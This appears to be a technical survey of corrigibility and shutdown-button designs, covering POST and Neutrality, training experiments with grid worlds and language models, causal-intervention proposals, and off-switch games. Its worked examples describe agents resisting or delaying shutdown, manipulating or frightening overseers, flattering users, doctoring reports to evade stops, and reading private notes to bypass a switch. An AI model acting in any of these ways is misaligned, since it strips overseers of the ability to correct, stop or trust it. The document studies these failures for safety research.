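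Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he'll be better off for not having paid. The tax dodger overlooks that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Thornley had already answered a similar objection, about a driver who refuses to pay a shady character to protect his windscreen. The driver makes a mistake only because he would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep his money and have a broken one. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. But its users may well want a longer run that gets more done, and Thorstad is right that they lose out.

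Neutrality alone doesn't settle many ordinary choices. Suppose an agent that manages a user's money can earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if the run is short and the second if it is long, so a rule that rejects an option for doing worse at any one length could reject either. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the expected utilities at each length and ignores how likely each length is. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can set how much a dollar in a short run counts relative to a dollar in a long one by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles.

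### Length as evidence

Neutrality compares X and Y "given" a length, and this could mean that the agent learns the length or that something forces it. Thornley means the first: the agent divides each gamble into its possible lengths and looks at what it expects within each part. The score under Neutrality+ is therefore

score(π) = Σ_l E[U_l | length = l; π]

where U_l is its utility function for runs of length l. This has the same form as Wentworth and Lorell's bargain, with conditioning in place of do(). Thornley describes a Neutrality+ agent as behaving like one that is certain it can't affect the probability of shutdown. The description fits only when the length of a run carries no information about anything else the agent cares about.

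Thornley gives an example where it does. An agent that has resisted shutdown and is still running may take this as a sign that it is powerful, and so expect to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips in a short run and 10 in a long one, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3. Neutrality no longer rules out resistance. If a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ favours resisting, because its total over the two lengths is 10 and the total for allowing shutdown is 4.

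It's easier to see what an intervention would change if the example includes the source of the agent's power. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. At the second step, it can make 10 paperclips if it is strong and 2 if it is weak. If it resists, it gives up the paperclip it would have made at the first step, and it succeeds only if it is strong. If it doesn't resist, the overseer lets it continue in one run in ten, whatever its strength.

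| Action | Learning that the run lasts 1 step | Learning that the run lasts 2 steps | Forcing the run to last 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Resist | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Forcing the length leaves the agent's chance of being strong at one half, so allowing is again better by one paperclip at both lengths. Thornley notes that the problem remains even under causal decision theory, which tells agents not to treat their own actions as evidence. The problem only requires the agent to treat the length as evidence.

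The same gap lets a neutral agent seek its own shutdown. Suppose the agent will collect 10 at the second step if a coin landed heads, and the overseer stops one run in ten after the first step. The agent can build an arm that shuts it down on tails, but doing so reduces its payoff at the second step by 1. Short runs are worth 0 with or without the arm. Long runs are worth 5 on average without it and 9 with it, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The chance of an early shutdown then rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the actual expected value falls from 4.5 to 4.05. If every run were forced to last two steps, the arm would reduce the expected value from 5 to 4, and the agent would not build it.

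Thornley gives several reasons why evidence of power should rarely cause trouble. An agent that allows shutdown and keeps running also gets good news, since it learns that the humans are willing to let it continue. Evidence of power is worth less to an agent that is already surer of its abilities, and people can give it more to lose by resisting. The most interesting reply is that surviving after a tiny effort to resist is even better evidence of power than surviving after a large one. The agent would therefore choose the tiny effort, which in Thornley's example raises its chance of continuing from 0.1 to 0.1001.

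This last reply makes the resistance harmless in that example, but it relies on the agent choosing actions by how impressive its survival would be. The arm shows that the same habit can be harmful elsewhere. Thornley's broader defence is that an agent with such motives won't give anything up to hide what it is doing, so people should be able to notice and stop it.

Logged data is easier to use with conditioning than with forcing. In a logged run that lasted 50 steps, the overseer did refrain from pressing, so nobody has to guess what she would do if the button didn't work. An agent can estimate the value of a plan at that length by averaging over the runs that reached it, without assuming anything about why she refrained. Such runs are still rare, and Neutrality+ can give them as much weight as common ones unless the designers scale the utilities differently.

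### Training agents to vary the length

POST is also easier to try than most of these designs, because designers can train for it with a modified reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues used small grid worlds where an agent collects coins (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, December 2025). In the main example, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent walks over a button that adds another 4. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

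The agent plays the same world 64 times in a row, without being able to tell the attempts apart. On attempt i, a coin worth c earns a reward of

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of earlier attempts in the series with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect at that length, and λ is 0.9. After two long runs, for example, a third long run earns 0.9 times the usual reward, while a short run earns about 1.11 times as much. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so its best option is to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this reward chooses between the lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

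They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it chooses between two lengths with equal probability and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Usefulness was the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
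|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Discouraging repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The agents with the ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button to extend the run, while the others pressed it about half the time. Since m may be hard to calculate for a real task, Thornley and colleagues also ran a test without dividing by it, in a world with one coin worth 1 and another of varying value. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10.

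The usefulness score doesn't measure the loss that concerns Thorstad. An agent that takes the best coin at each length but chooses the length at random, with equal odds, collects 2.5 on average, when it could have had 3 every time. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, because designers could make the coins in the longer run as valuable as they liked and the agent would still choose the length at random. Thornley and colleagues chose their measure deliberately, since an agent that always went for the larger total would prefer longer runs.

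In a follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grid worlds with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 worlds with different designs. Agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. The agents with the new reward were also more useful in the new worlds, scoring 0.742 under both algorithms, against 0.667 and 0.635 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better in the training worlds, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice helped to prevent overfitting.

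In these grid worlds, the agent's own moves determine how long the run lasts, so the length is evidence only of which moves the agent made. The results therefore don't show whether an agent would treat survival as evidence.

A test on language models was closer to the choice between allowing and resisting shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of grid worlds, then gave it 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. Doing so would lower its reward at each run length. The model chose to influence the overseer 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained with the ordinary reward.

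A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a larger test with two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models trained on 2,048 prompts about tasks with a known length, each offering a good and a bad option for a short run and for a long one. After training, both split their choices almost evenly between the good short option and the good long one. They then faced gambles. In 500 prompts, the model could delay its likely shutdown in a way that raised its expected score but lowered its score at every length.

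| Model | Average probability of delaying shutdown, before → after training | Share of prompts where delaying was the likeliest choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.620 → 0.297 | 0.594 → 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.418 → 0.227 | 0.530 → 0.000 |

The change is substantial, given that the models had never trained on gambles. It supports Thornley's claim that POST predisposes agents to Neutrality. However, the models still chose the delay with a probability of between a fifth and a third, whereas a fully neutral agent would never choose it.

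Control prompts were used to check whether the models had learned to weigh the score at each length or just to avoid anything that affects shutdown. Qwen still favoured delaying shutdown when that raised its score at every length, and was close to indifferent when delaying did not lower its score. Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even when that raised its score at every length, so part of its improvement on the main test may come from a general aversion to influencing shutdown.

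## Intervening on the overseer's wish to press

The agent had a reason to lock the circuit breaker because do(no press) keeps the button unpressed while the overseer still wants to press it. *Stop button*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, instead intervenes one step earlier in the causal chain, on the overseer's wish to press the button.

Let W be 1 if the overseer wants to press the button and 0 if she doesn't. The agent picks the plan with the highest

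score(π) = E[stopped | do(W = 1); π] + E[U_N | do(W = 0); π]

In the post, this is U = B_s + V_f. "Stopped" rewards runs in which someone presses the button and the agent shuts down soon afterwards, say within a minute. The proposer describes the agent as permanently 50% sure that it should stop, with people's wishes as its evidence.

In the breaker example, a full run was worth 50 and locking the breaker subtracted 2. With the wish held at 0, the overseer never goes to the breaker, so leaving it unlocked is worth 50 and locking it is worth 48.

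### Blocking, provoking and watching

Suppose being stopped and a full run of work are each worth 10, and an overseer who wants to press the button succeeds 95% of the time.

| Plan | She wants to press | She doesn't want to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 9.5 | 10 | 19.5 |
| Frighten her | 9.5 | 9 | 18.5 |
| Press the button at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button | 0 | 9 | 9 |
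| Watch her and press on her behalf | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |

Frightening the overseer takes effort and can't change a wish that the intervention has already fixed. The agent gains nothing by destroying the button if she doesn't want to press it, and loses the whole reward for stopping if she does. Under do(press), by contrast, the agent would lose only the effort of destroying it.

The proposer admits the flaw in the last row. People who wish to press the button sometimes trip on the way to it, so the agent would build an elaborate system to detect their wishes and press the button for them. It would also have an incentive to keep people alive, since the dead can't act on a wish, but the proposer worries that it might keep them alive in conditions worse than death.

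Successors also remain a problem. If the agent shuts down on request but its drones go on to kill everyone, it still gets a perfect score on both terms. It also has a reason to build helpers that ignore the button, in case something other than a person presses it. The proposer leaves this problem to a separate measure of the agent's impact on the world.

### Monday and Tuesday

The most persistent critic in the comments was Nate Soares, lead author of the 2015 model, writing as So8res. He used the same name to answer questions from the public in June 2015, shortly after he became executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

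Soares asked how the agent would behave on two days. On Monday its work goes badly, and being shut down starts to look like the better outcome. It considers scaring people into pressing the button, but refrains because only a wish imposed by intervention counts. On Tuesday it starts building something that will kill everyone, and the horrified humans want to stop it. By the same reasoning, it can lock them out, because they want to press "for causes" and it has no evidence of an "act-of-god-style" intervention. Soares couldn't see how the humans' wish could give the agent a reason to stop on Tuesday without also giving it a reason to provoke that wish on Monday.

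The proposer answered by describing how the agent is trained. It learns by acting in a simulated world made of two linked models, one of physics and one of people. Designers impose a wish by swapping the model of people. They let the agent follow its current policy, including whatever it does to provoke opposition, then switch on the wish to press and train the agent to let people stop it. An agent that had built a lockable lair would therefore learn not to lock it. The agent has no special way to detect interventions, and imposing the wish to press changes nothing if people already have it.

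Soares replied that a capable agent would notice the intervention. In training, people's wishes about shutdown never depend on the agent's conduct, although everything else obeys ordinary cause and effect. The best explanation is that some strange force is acting on human brains. Once deployed, the agent sees people become alarmed at what it does and concludes that the force has gone. Its training never covered this case, and it might keep people away from the button while it waits for the interventions to resume.

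The proposer thought that a neural network would learn an exception for this one kind of wish, because every training run would confirm it. Soares doubted that an agent's reasoning would stay so close to what training had rewarded. He pointed out that evolution never rewarded people for inventing condoms, but it gave them a general ability to work things out, which they used to invent condoms anyway.

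He also found that the agent could test which case it was in by frightening people and seeing whether they tried to press the button. The proposer then corrected the post to say that, until the designers switch on the wish to press, the simulated people should follow the model in which nobody wants to press, so that their behaviour never depends on the agent. This blocks the test but weakens the answer about Tuesday, because in a training run a wish to press can now follow a lair only by coincidence.

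### A history of wishes

The correction made the timing of wishes matter. If wishes can change during a run, an overseer who wants to press early on may later change their mind, so the agent has a reason to resist the first attempt and wait. The proposer suggested that W = 0 should mean that nobody ever wants to press, and W = 1 that somebody does at some point. In a ten-step run, W = 0 then covers only one of the 1,024 possible histories of wishes, and W = 1 covers the rest.

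Soares eventually restated the idea without reference to training. In this version, the agent is certain that it can't influence how strongly people wish to stop it at any point. It wants to be stopped if the strength of that wish ever crosses a threshold, and otherwise to do its work. Soares found no immediate way to break this version and thought it had "the core of a good idea". He still doubted that the training would produce such an agent, and he noted that outsiders could win bets against it.

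The proposer saw a problem with the restatement. If the path is a long series of independent coin tosses, it will almost certainly cross the threshold eventually, so the agent might as well press the button immediately.

Soares added that his institute had considered a similar design, in which a hidden variable determines whether the agent should stop and the agent believes it can't affect that variable. That agent is built to act as though the variable were true after a press, without treating the press as evidence about it. The agent in *Stop button* does treat a press as evidence, which gives it a reason to keep the button working. But it needs a larger false belief, because it must also think that its conduct has no effect on whether people press.

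### One wish or several

The proposer claims that imposing a wish the overseer already has changes nothing. This is the consistency condition, applied to the wish instead of the press. It holds automatically in a causal model where W is a single yes-or-no variable.

W = 1 describes many states of mind. An overseer who has just seen the agent cut through an area where people work may shout, call a colleague and run for the button. If a designer has switched on the wish instead, the overseer may get up at an arbitrary moment and give an arbitrary reason. The overseer wants to press in both cases, but the agent can see the difference and respond to it.

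Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with body weight. People can lose ten kilograms by exercising, eating less, having surgery, smoking or falling ill, and these have different effects on how long they live. The effect of losing ten kilograms therefore has no single value unless the method is specified. A study that mixes methods can at best estimate an average effect for its own mixture, which may be a poor guide for people who lose weight in other ways.

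Suppose an agent stops when a calm overseer wants to press, but locks the door when an alarmed one does. If 98% of the wishes imposed in training look calm, the agent scores 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 out of 10 for stopping. If every real wish comes from alarm, it scores 0. Both scores are correct values of "stopped, given that she wants to press", but they differ because they are computed over different mixtures of wishes.

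In a follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, the proposer accepts that the original formula was undefined, because people can want to stop an agent in many ways and at many times. The repaired version averages over a chosen distribution for each case:

U = E[B_s], averaged over ways of wanting to stop the agent, + E[V_f], averaged over ways of not wanting to

The designers must now choose the mixture, and the post explains why training can't easily correct a bad choice. Imposed wishes sometimes follow the agent's conduct by coincidence, but long strings of coincidences are rare. Suppose an imposed wish has a 0.1 chance of starting just after the agent does something alarming. A policy of ignoring the overseer at the first such coincidence loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 point in training, while a policy of ignoring her only after five in a row loses 0.1^5 × 10 = 0.0001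 points, which is too little for training to correct reliably.

The proposer therefore thinks the design may still work for a stop button, since the agent shuts down after the first press and sees little evidence that people are reacting to it. With continuing control, that evidence accumulates. The post's example is an agent that orders food for a meetup. In training, people announce at random moments what they want to eat, and the agent treats this as a sign of the hidden preference that determines its reward. In reality, they object each time it suggests something they find unethical. After enough objections, the agent can infer that its own suggestions cause them. The objections are then no evidence of the hidden preference, and the agent has no reason to respect them. A pause button would create the same problem.

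Even the defence of the one-press case seems too generous, because it assumes that the agent starts out ignorant of how people react. An agent that has learned about people from ordinary text already knows that they object to dangerous machines, so it may not need even one coincidence, let alone five.

However, the objection applies to what training produces, and an agent that exactly maximised the score would behave differently. The formula counts only worlds with an imposed wish. If such an agent sees an alarmed overseer reach for the button, the only counted worlds that match this observation are those with W = 1, where stopping scores highest. This holds however unlikely the coincidence is, as long as it isn't impossible. So Soares's Tuesday agent doesn't follow from the formula itself, as long as the designers' mixture includes some alarmed overseers.

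### Making the imposed wish more realistic

The obvious remedy, imposing wishes that resemble real ones, brings back the motive for manipulation because real wishes depend on what the agent does. The agent can soothe or provoke a simulated overseer who becomes alarmed for good reasons.

The proposer considered generating the simulated people's behaviour from their reactions to the agent's current policy, then improving the policy as though that behaviour were fixed. A solution is a policy that is a best reply to the wishes it produces, much like Taylor's solution to the paperclip game. The proposer worried that training might oscillate forever without reaching such a policy.

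In a later comment, the proposer tried combining interventions with conditioning. The agent would separately consider the situations in which people actually want to stop it and those in which they don't. Within each group, it would score well if forcing the wish either way led to the right result. This keeps the situations realistic, but conditioning can still select for bizarre worlds. If the agent openly seizes the button and starts mass-producing paperclips, the condition that nobody wants to stop it favors worlds such as one where a black hole has swallowed the Earth. The agent might then behave well only because it dislikes black holes, which the proposer didn't consider a sane reason.

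The stand-in events that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose suggest another remedy. In their example, a robot serves drinks at a concert, and its reward for drinks counts only the random 1% of customers whose ID a human checks. The robot therefore has to treat every customer as someone who might be checked. For shutdown, an overseer could follow a sealed random schedule in some runs, pressing only when it calls for a press, and the agent's reward could count only those runs. An agent that could never rule out a scheduled press would have a reason to stop for every press. But scheduled presses would have to be indistinguishable from those made out of alarm, and in scheduled runs with no press, the overseer would have to refrain whatever the agent did, which is as dangerous as ignoring alarms at random.

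### Wish, button or signal

Designers can also intervene further downstream, at the button. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an agent built this way, which ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off when it sees the press. The agent makes no serious effort to press the button, but if somebody leaves the button on the floor, the agent won't avoid stepping on it.

Armstrong's original 2010 report on utility indifference intervenes even further along the chain, on the signal between the button and whatever stops the agent. In its example, a guard holds a detonator, and the design makes the agent indifferent to a chance event X in the chain leading to the explosion. Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement for X. If X = 1, the explosives almost certainly go off, but the agent gets the same kind of compensation as in the 2015 model, based on everything that happened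 before X. It therefore has no reason to seize the explosives in advance.

| Intervention on | What the agent has a reason to protect | What it may damage for convenience |
|---|---|---|
| The wish | The button, its wiring and people's ability to press it | What people know about the agent; the means of stopping its helpers |
| The button | An accurate reading of the button | People's access to the button; other ways of stopping the agent |
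| The signal | Nothing in the chain | The guard, the detonator and the explosives |

The signal is the easiest of the three to intervene on cleanly. A measurement that happens to give 0 is no different from one forced to give 0, so consistency is not a concern. The result also gives no information about anything earlier, so conditioning on it and forcing it give the same answer, and the agent can't gain from a trick like the coin and the arm. A wish has neither advantage, because it comes in many versions and reflects what the overseer has seen.

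But intervening on the signal makes the imagined world stranger, because the guard presses the detonator and nothing happens. He is then in the same position as the overseer who went to the breaker. If the intervention is on the wish instead, the agent plans for a guard who never wanted to press.

Armstrong proved indifference only for the time before X. Once the measurement gives 1, the compensation is constant, so the agent again ranks the remaining possibilities by its original utility function. If the agent has time to react before the explosion, it will try to prevent it.

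## An overseer who responds to the agent's behaviour

Interventions on the wish, the button or the signal take the decision away from the overseer, at least in the counterfactual world the agent considers. Carey and Everitt leave the decision with her and ask how she and the agent would have to behave for her requests to protect her. They then ask which designs produce an agent that behaves this way.

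In their model, the agent makes a first decision, the human has one chance to request shutdown, the agent makes a second decision, and the system either shuts down or keeps running. H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, as B = 1 did earlier. S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and U_stop is the utility she would get if something forced the system to shut down.

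### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a plan π shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. "Info" stands for everything the human knows when she decides, and the agent follows π throughout.

**Obedience.** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

**Vigilance.** If E[U | info] < E[U_stop | info], then H = 0.

**Caution.** E[U_stop] ≥ 0

Obedience is defined with a static intervention, which forces a request whatever the human has seen, so it also covers requests she would never make. Vigilance is defined on the natural course, where she makes her own requests in response to what she sees. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for her than stopping, and she may ask at other times too. The agent has to ensure that she is vigilant, which it can't do if it deceives her about its plans.

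Caution rules out cases where the agent harms the human even though she is vigilant and it is obedient. Suppose an agent takes over a power grid in such a way that letting it run leaves the human 10 units worse off than if the agent had never existed, and stopping it leaves her 50 units worse off. She has no reason to request shutdown, so she counts as vigilant, and the agent would obey if she asked.

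Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, she requests shutdown and the agent stops, so she gets the value of stopping. In all other situations, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Her overall expected utility is therefore at least E[U_stop], and caution ensures that this is not negative. The proof needs consistency to apply obedience, which is defined for forced requests, to requests the human makes herself.

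The paper also defines a weaker form of obedience, which requires only that the agent obey every request the human actually makes. Designers can confirm this from ordinary logs. To test full obedience, they also need requests in situations where the human would normally stay silent. They can get these by sending some requests at random, which is much safer than ignoring alarms at random.

### A chatbot that does the opposite of what it's told

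Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The user is equally likely to value the conversation (L = 1) or not (L = 0). If the chatbot keeps running, she gets 1 when L = 1 and −1 when L = 0. If it stops, she gets 0. She normally asks it to stop exactly when L = 0, but the chatbot can manipulate her into asking exactly when L = 1. The chatbot then either obeys her or does the opposite.

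| Plan | Obedient? | Is the user vigilant? | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect her and obey | Yes | Yes | ½ |
| Manipulate her and obey | Yes | No | −½ |
| Respect her and do the opposite | No | Yes | −½ |
| Manipulate her and do the opposite | No | Yes | ½ |

Under the last plan, which Carey and Everitt call manipulate-invert, the chatbot reverses her request twice and so stops exactly when she would want it to. She is vigilant only in a technical sense, because the chatbot never keeps running when that would harm her, so she never needs to ask it to stop. They call such a plan shutdown aligned because the agent shuts down when it should, whether or not she asks it to.

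On these numbers, manipulate-invert is as good for the user as respect-obey. But this depends on the chatbot knowing exactly how its manipulation works. If the manipulation has no effect on a particular user, the chatbot runs when she wants it to stop and vice versa, and her expected utility falls to −½.

### When the user changes her mind

A user in control of a chatbot should be able to change her mind about what she wants and still get a good result. In 2020, Alexander Turner made this idea into a test called non-obstruction, and Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to pass it.

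In Carey and Everitt's version, a change of mind replaces two functions in the causal model, giving the human a new utility function, g^U, and a new rule, g^H, for deciding when to request shutdown. The new rule can respond to everything she sees, so it is a dynamic regime. A plan is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, under each change, it gives her at least as much expected utility as shutting down would.

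Suppose the chatbot's user comes to care only about obedience. She gets 1 if the chatbot does what she asked and −1 if it doesn't, and she makes requests as before. Respect-obey always gives her 1. Manipulate-invert always gives her −1, which is worse than the average of 0 she would get from a forced shutdown, since shutdown would match her request half the time. A shutdown aligned agent can therefore obstruct her, even though it served her perfectly before her preferences changed.

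Carey and Everitt prove in Theorem 14 that a plan is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that preserves vigilance. In the forward direction, a change of mind alters when the human asks for shutdown but not what happens once she has asked, because do(H = 0) overrides any rule for making requests. An obedient agent therefore stays obedient. The human stays vigilant by assumption, so she still does at least as well as under shutdown.

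The argument for the other direction shows that an agent with any chance of disobeying, however small, fails the test for some change in the human's values and her rule for making requests. Suppose an agent would ignore one request in 1,000, and a run is otherwise worth 10. If the human's new values count an ignored request as −10,000 and her new rule is always to make a request, her average falls to 9.99 − 10 = −0.01, which is worse than shutdown.

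The theorem doesn't protect a user who starts to like the chatbot and stops paying attention, because that change doesn't preserve vigilance. It also leaves out caution, so an agent that has made shutdown disastrous by becoming indispensable still passes, because it only has to do better than that shutdown.

### What causal indifference guarantees

Causal indifference scores a plan with the press fixed each way and adds the two results. For the shutdown half, Carey and Everitt let U_S impose a fine of k if the system is still running. Their Proposition 17 says that this design returns a shutdown instructable plan for some k, provided that

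1. some obedient plan exists, and
2. for every large enough k, the best-scoring plans ensure vigilance and are cautious.

The proof makes the penalty k so large that a disobedient plan is never the best one. Suppose the best normal value is 50, and every disobedient plan ignores at least one forced request in 100. Then k has to exceed 2 × 50 / 0.01 = 10,000.

The corresponding result for utility indifference is weaker. It guarantees obedience only for requests the human actually makes, and it assumes that the agent can still obey after whatever first action it prefers. The result for causal indifference assumes only that at least one plan leaves shutdown possible.

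Carey and Everitt call the vigilance part of the second condition a bridging assumption: an agent that doesn't care whether a request comes must also leave the human able to judge whether to make one. The proof derives obedience, but it assumes vigilance and caution. Their appendix gives an example in which the agent has no motive to affect the request and still leaves the human misinformed. (The formulas printed with the example contradict its description, so the version below keeps the description and uses new numbers.)

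Suppose a user is equally likely to want a chatbot to continue or to stop. If it continues, she gets 1 in the first case and −4 in the second. Without flattery, she asks it to stop whenever stopping would be better for her. If the chatbot flatters her, she fails to ask in half of those cases. Under its normal goal, the chatbot gets 1 for running and an extra 0.1 for flattering her, perhaps because flattered users type more.

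The chatbot obeys a forced request whether it flatters or is honest, so whichever way the request is fixed, flattery scores 1.1 and honesty scores 1, and the chatbot flatters her. Her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.5, compared with 0.5 under the honest plan and 0 under shutdown. Any positive bonus for flattery would have the same result.

The intervention does weaken the motive to flatter. If a stopped run were worth 0 and the chatbot expected the user's own requests, honesty would score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and flattery 0.75 × 1.1 = 0.825. Any penalty for flattery above 0.1 would stop a causally indifferent chatbot from flattering her, while an ordinary one would still flatter her at any penalty up to 0.325. But neither chatbot has a reason to tell her anything she needs to know.

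Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the agent's reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. It works by definition, but vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could specify this utility could simply have the agent maximise it.

### One step at a time

In a footnote, Carey and Everitt suggest that their one-request model also covers long interactions. For each time t, one can define a separate one-step problem in which the agent's first decision is everything it did before t and its second is its t-th decision.

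Each of these problems combines a forced request with the human's usual behaviour. The problem for step 8 forces a request at step 8, but the presses at steps 1 to 7 follow her usual habits. It therefore tests obedience only after histories that those habits can produce.

Suppose an alarm sounds at step 1 in half of all runs, and the overseer always responds by shutting the agent down. The agent obeys every request except at step 2 of a run in which an alarm went unanswered. It is fully obedient in the step-1 problem, and also in the step-2 problem, because every run with an alarm has ended by then. If the overseer instead tolerates one alarm, half of the runs reach step 2 after an unanswered alarm, and the agent's obedience at step 2 falls from 1 to 0.5.

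This invalidates the step in the proof of Theorem 14 where do(H = 0) overrides the human's new rule. In a run with many steps, forcing the request at step 2 overrides her rule only at that step, after her new rule at step 1 has already changed which pasts occur. To rule out such an agent, designers would have to require obedience after every possible past, including those her current habits prevent.

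Small chances of a lapse also add up over a run. If an overseer is vigilant with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, she has at least one lapse in about 39% of 50-step runs.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study long runs without modelling requests, asking how long an agent takes to reach a shutdown state that it can't leave. They show that if every nearly optimal plan reaches such a state in fewer than N steps on average, plans even closer to optimal take fewer than N + 1 on average in a sufficiently similar environment. The result excludes agents that "play dead" by entering a state that resembles shutdown but that they can leave. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lets an agent resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision, as long as it shuts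 down later.

### New rules and new plans

In Theorem 14, the human changes her rule and the agent keeps its plan. A real agent may find out about the new rule and change its plan too. *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes these cases. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents choose their plans, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention happens afterwards, so they can't, even if their plans no longer make sense.

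The g-formula stays correct for any given plan π when the rule g for the presses changes. But if the agent re-plans, π changes along with g, and a calculation that replaces only g gives the value of a plan the agent no longer follows.

Suppose an agent reports on each job before it goes through, and one job in five contains an error. If the job goes through, the overseer gets a payoff of 10 from a sound job and −30 from a faulty one, while the agent gets 10 either way. If she stops the job, both get 0. The agent can also doctor its reports so that they never mention errors, which lowers its payoff by 1 per job. Until now, the overseer has stopped one job in ten at random. The agent has therefore reported honestly, because it gets 9 per job on average from honest reports and 8 from doctored ones.

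She now considers stopping a job if and only if the report mentions an error. Her logs satisfy consistency, sequential ignorability and positivity for this rule, and the g-formula predicts that she will get

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Under the new rule, however, honesty is worth 8 to the agent and doctoring 10 − 1 = 9. It starts to doctor the reports, no report ever mentions an error, and she gets

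0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2.

As with the plan that silenced the alarm, the rule depends on a record that the agent can change. Suppose instead that an independent inspector finds the errors, and that the agent can remove them in advance for a penalty of 1 per job. Under the random stops, the agent left the errors in, because removing them would have lowered its score from 9 to 8. When the overseer stops every job with an error, the agent scores 8 if it does nothing and 9 if it removes the errors, so it removes them. The formula again predicts 8, but she gets 10. Re-planning can therefore make a prediction from logs too high or too low, depending on what the agent can do to the record.

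One solution is to calculate the agent's best plan under each proposed rule and put that plan into the formula. This requires knowing the agent's goals and the effects of actions it has never taken. The old logs contain no doctored reports, so positivity fails for the agent's own actions.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) represents such problems by adding a variable to the causal diagram for each player's decision rule, with arrows showing which other rules and probabilities matter to the player's choice. A pre-policy intervention changes one of these added variables, and its effects spread to the other players' rules. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to interventions that players know about when making some decisions but not others. For example, an agent that learns at step 5 that the overseer has changed her rule can re-plan from then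 on, but its first four actions still follow the old plan.

Static designs have the advantage that designers can predict the effect of a new oversight rule while holding the agent's plan fixed. An agent that scores its plans with the button fixed as never pressed has no reason to re-plan when the real overseer changes her rule, because her rule doesn't appear in its score. Taylor's agent is an exception, since it draws its odds from the presses its own plan produces.

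### Off-switch games

The overseer can re-plan too. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points out that if another player observes a plan and responds strategically, the two plans can influence each other along paths that the causal diagram doesn't show. Game-theoretic models account for this by treating the human overseer as a player.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the simplest model of this kind. A robot can act without oversight, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. The robot aims to do what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it believes that an action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's value, allows it when it is worth 10 and switches the robot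 off otherwise, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot keeps the switch working because a press gives it information, so its motive depends on how much it can learn from the human. Designs based on do(press), by contrast, stop the agent from treating a press as evidence. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to the probability that the human acts rationally and the probability, in the agent's view, that she prefers a given option. With payoffs of 10 and −10, a robot that is 60% sure the action is good waits only if the human errs less than 40% of the time, and one that is 90% sure waits only if she errs less than 10% of the time.

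An overconfident robot therefore takes control when it shouldn't. If it is 90% sure that an action is good, but the true probability is 60% and the human errs 20% of the time, the robot acts at once. Acting is worth 2 on average, whereas waiting would have been worth 4.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) also points out that a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. It says Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had flagged this condition themselves. With a human who errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4 to the robot that is 60% sure. If it could instead learn exactly what she wants by reading her private notes, at a loss of 1, that would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, and it would have no use for the switch.

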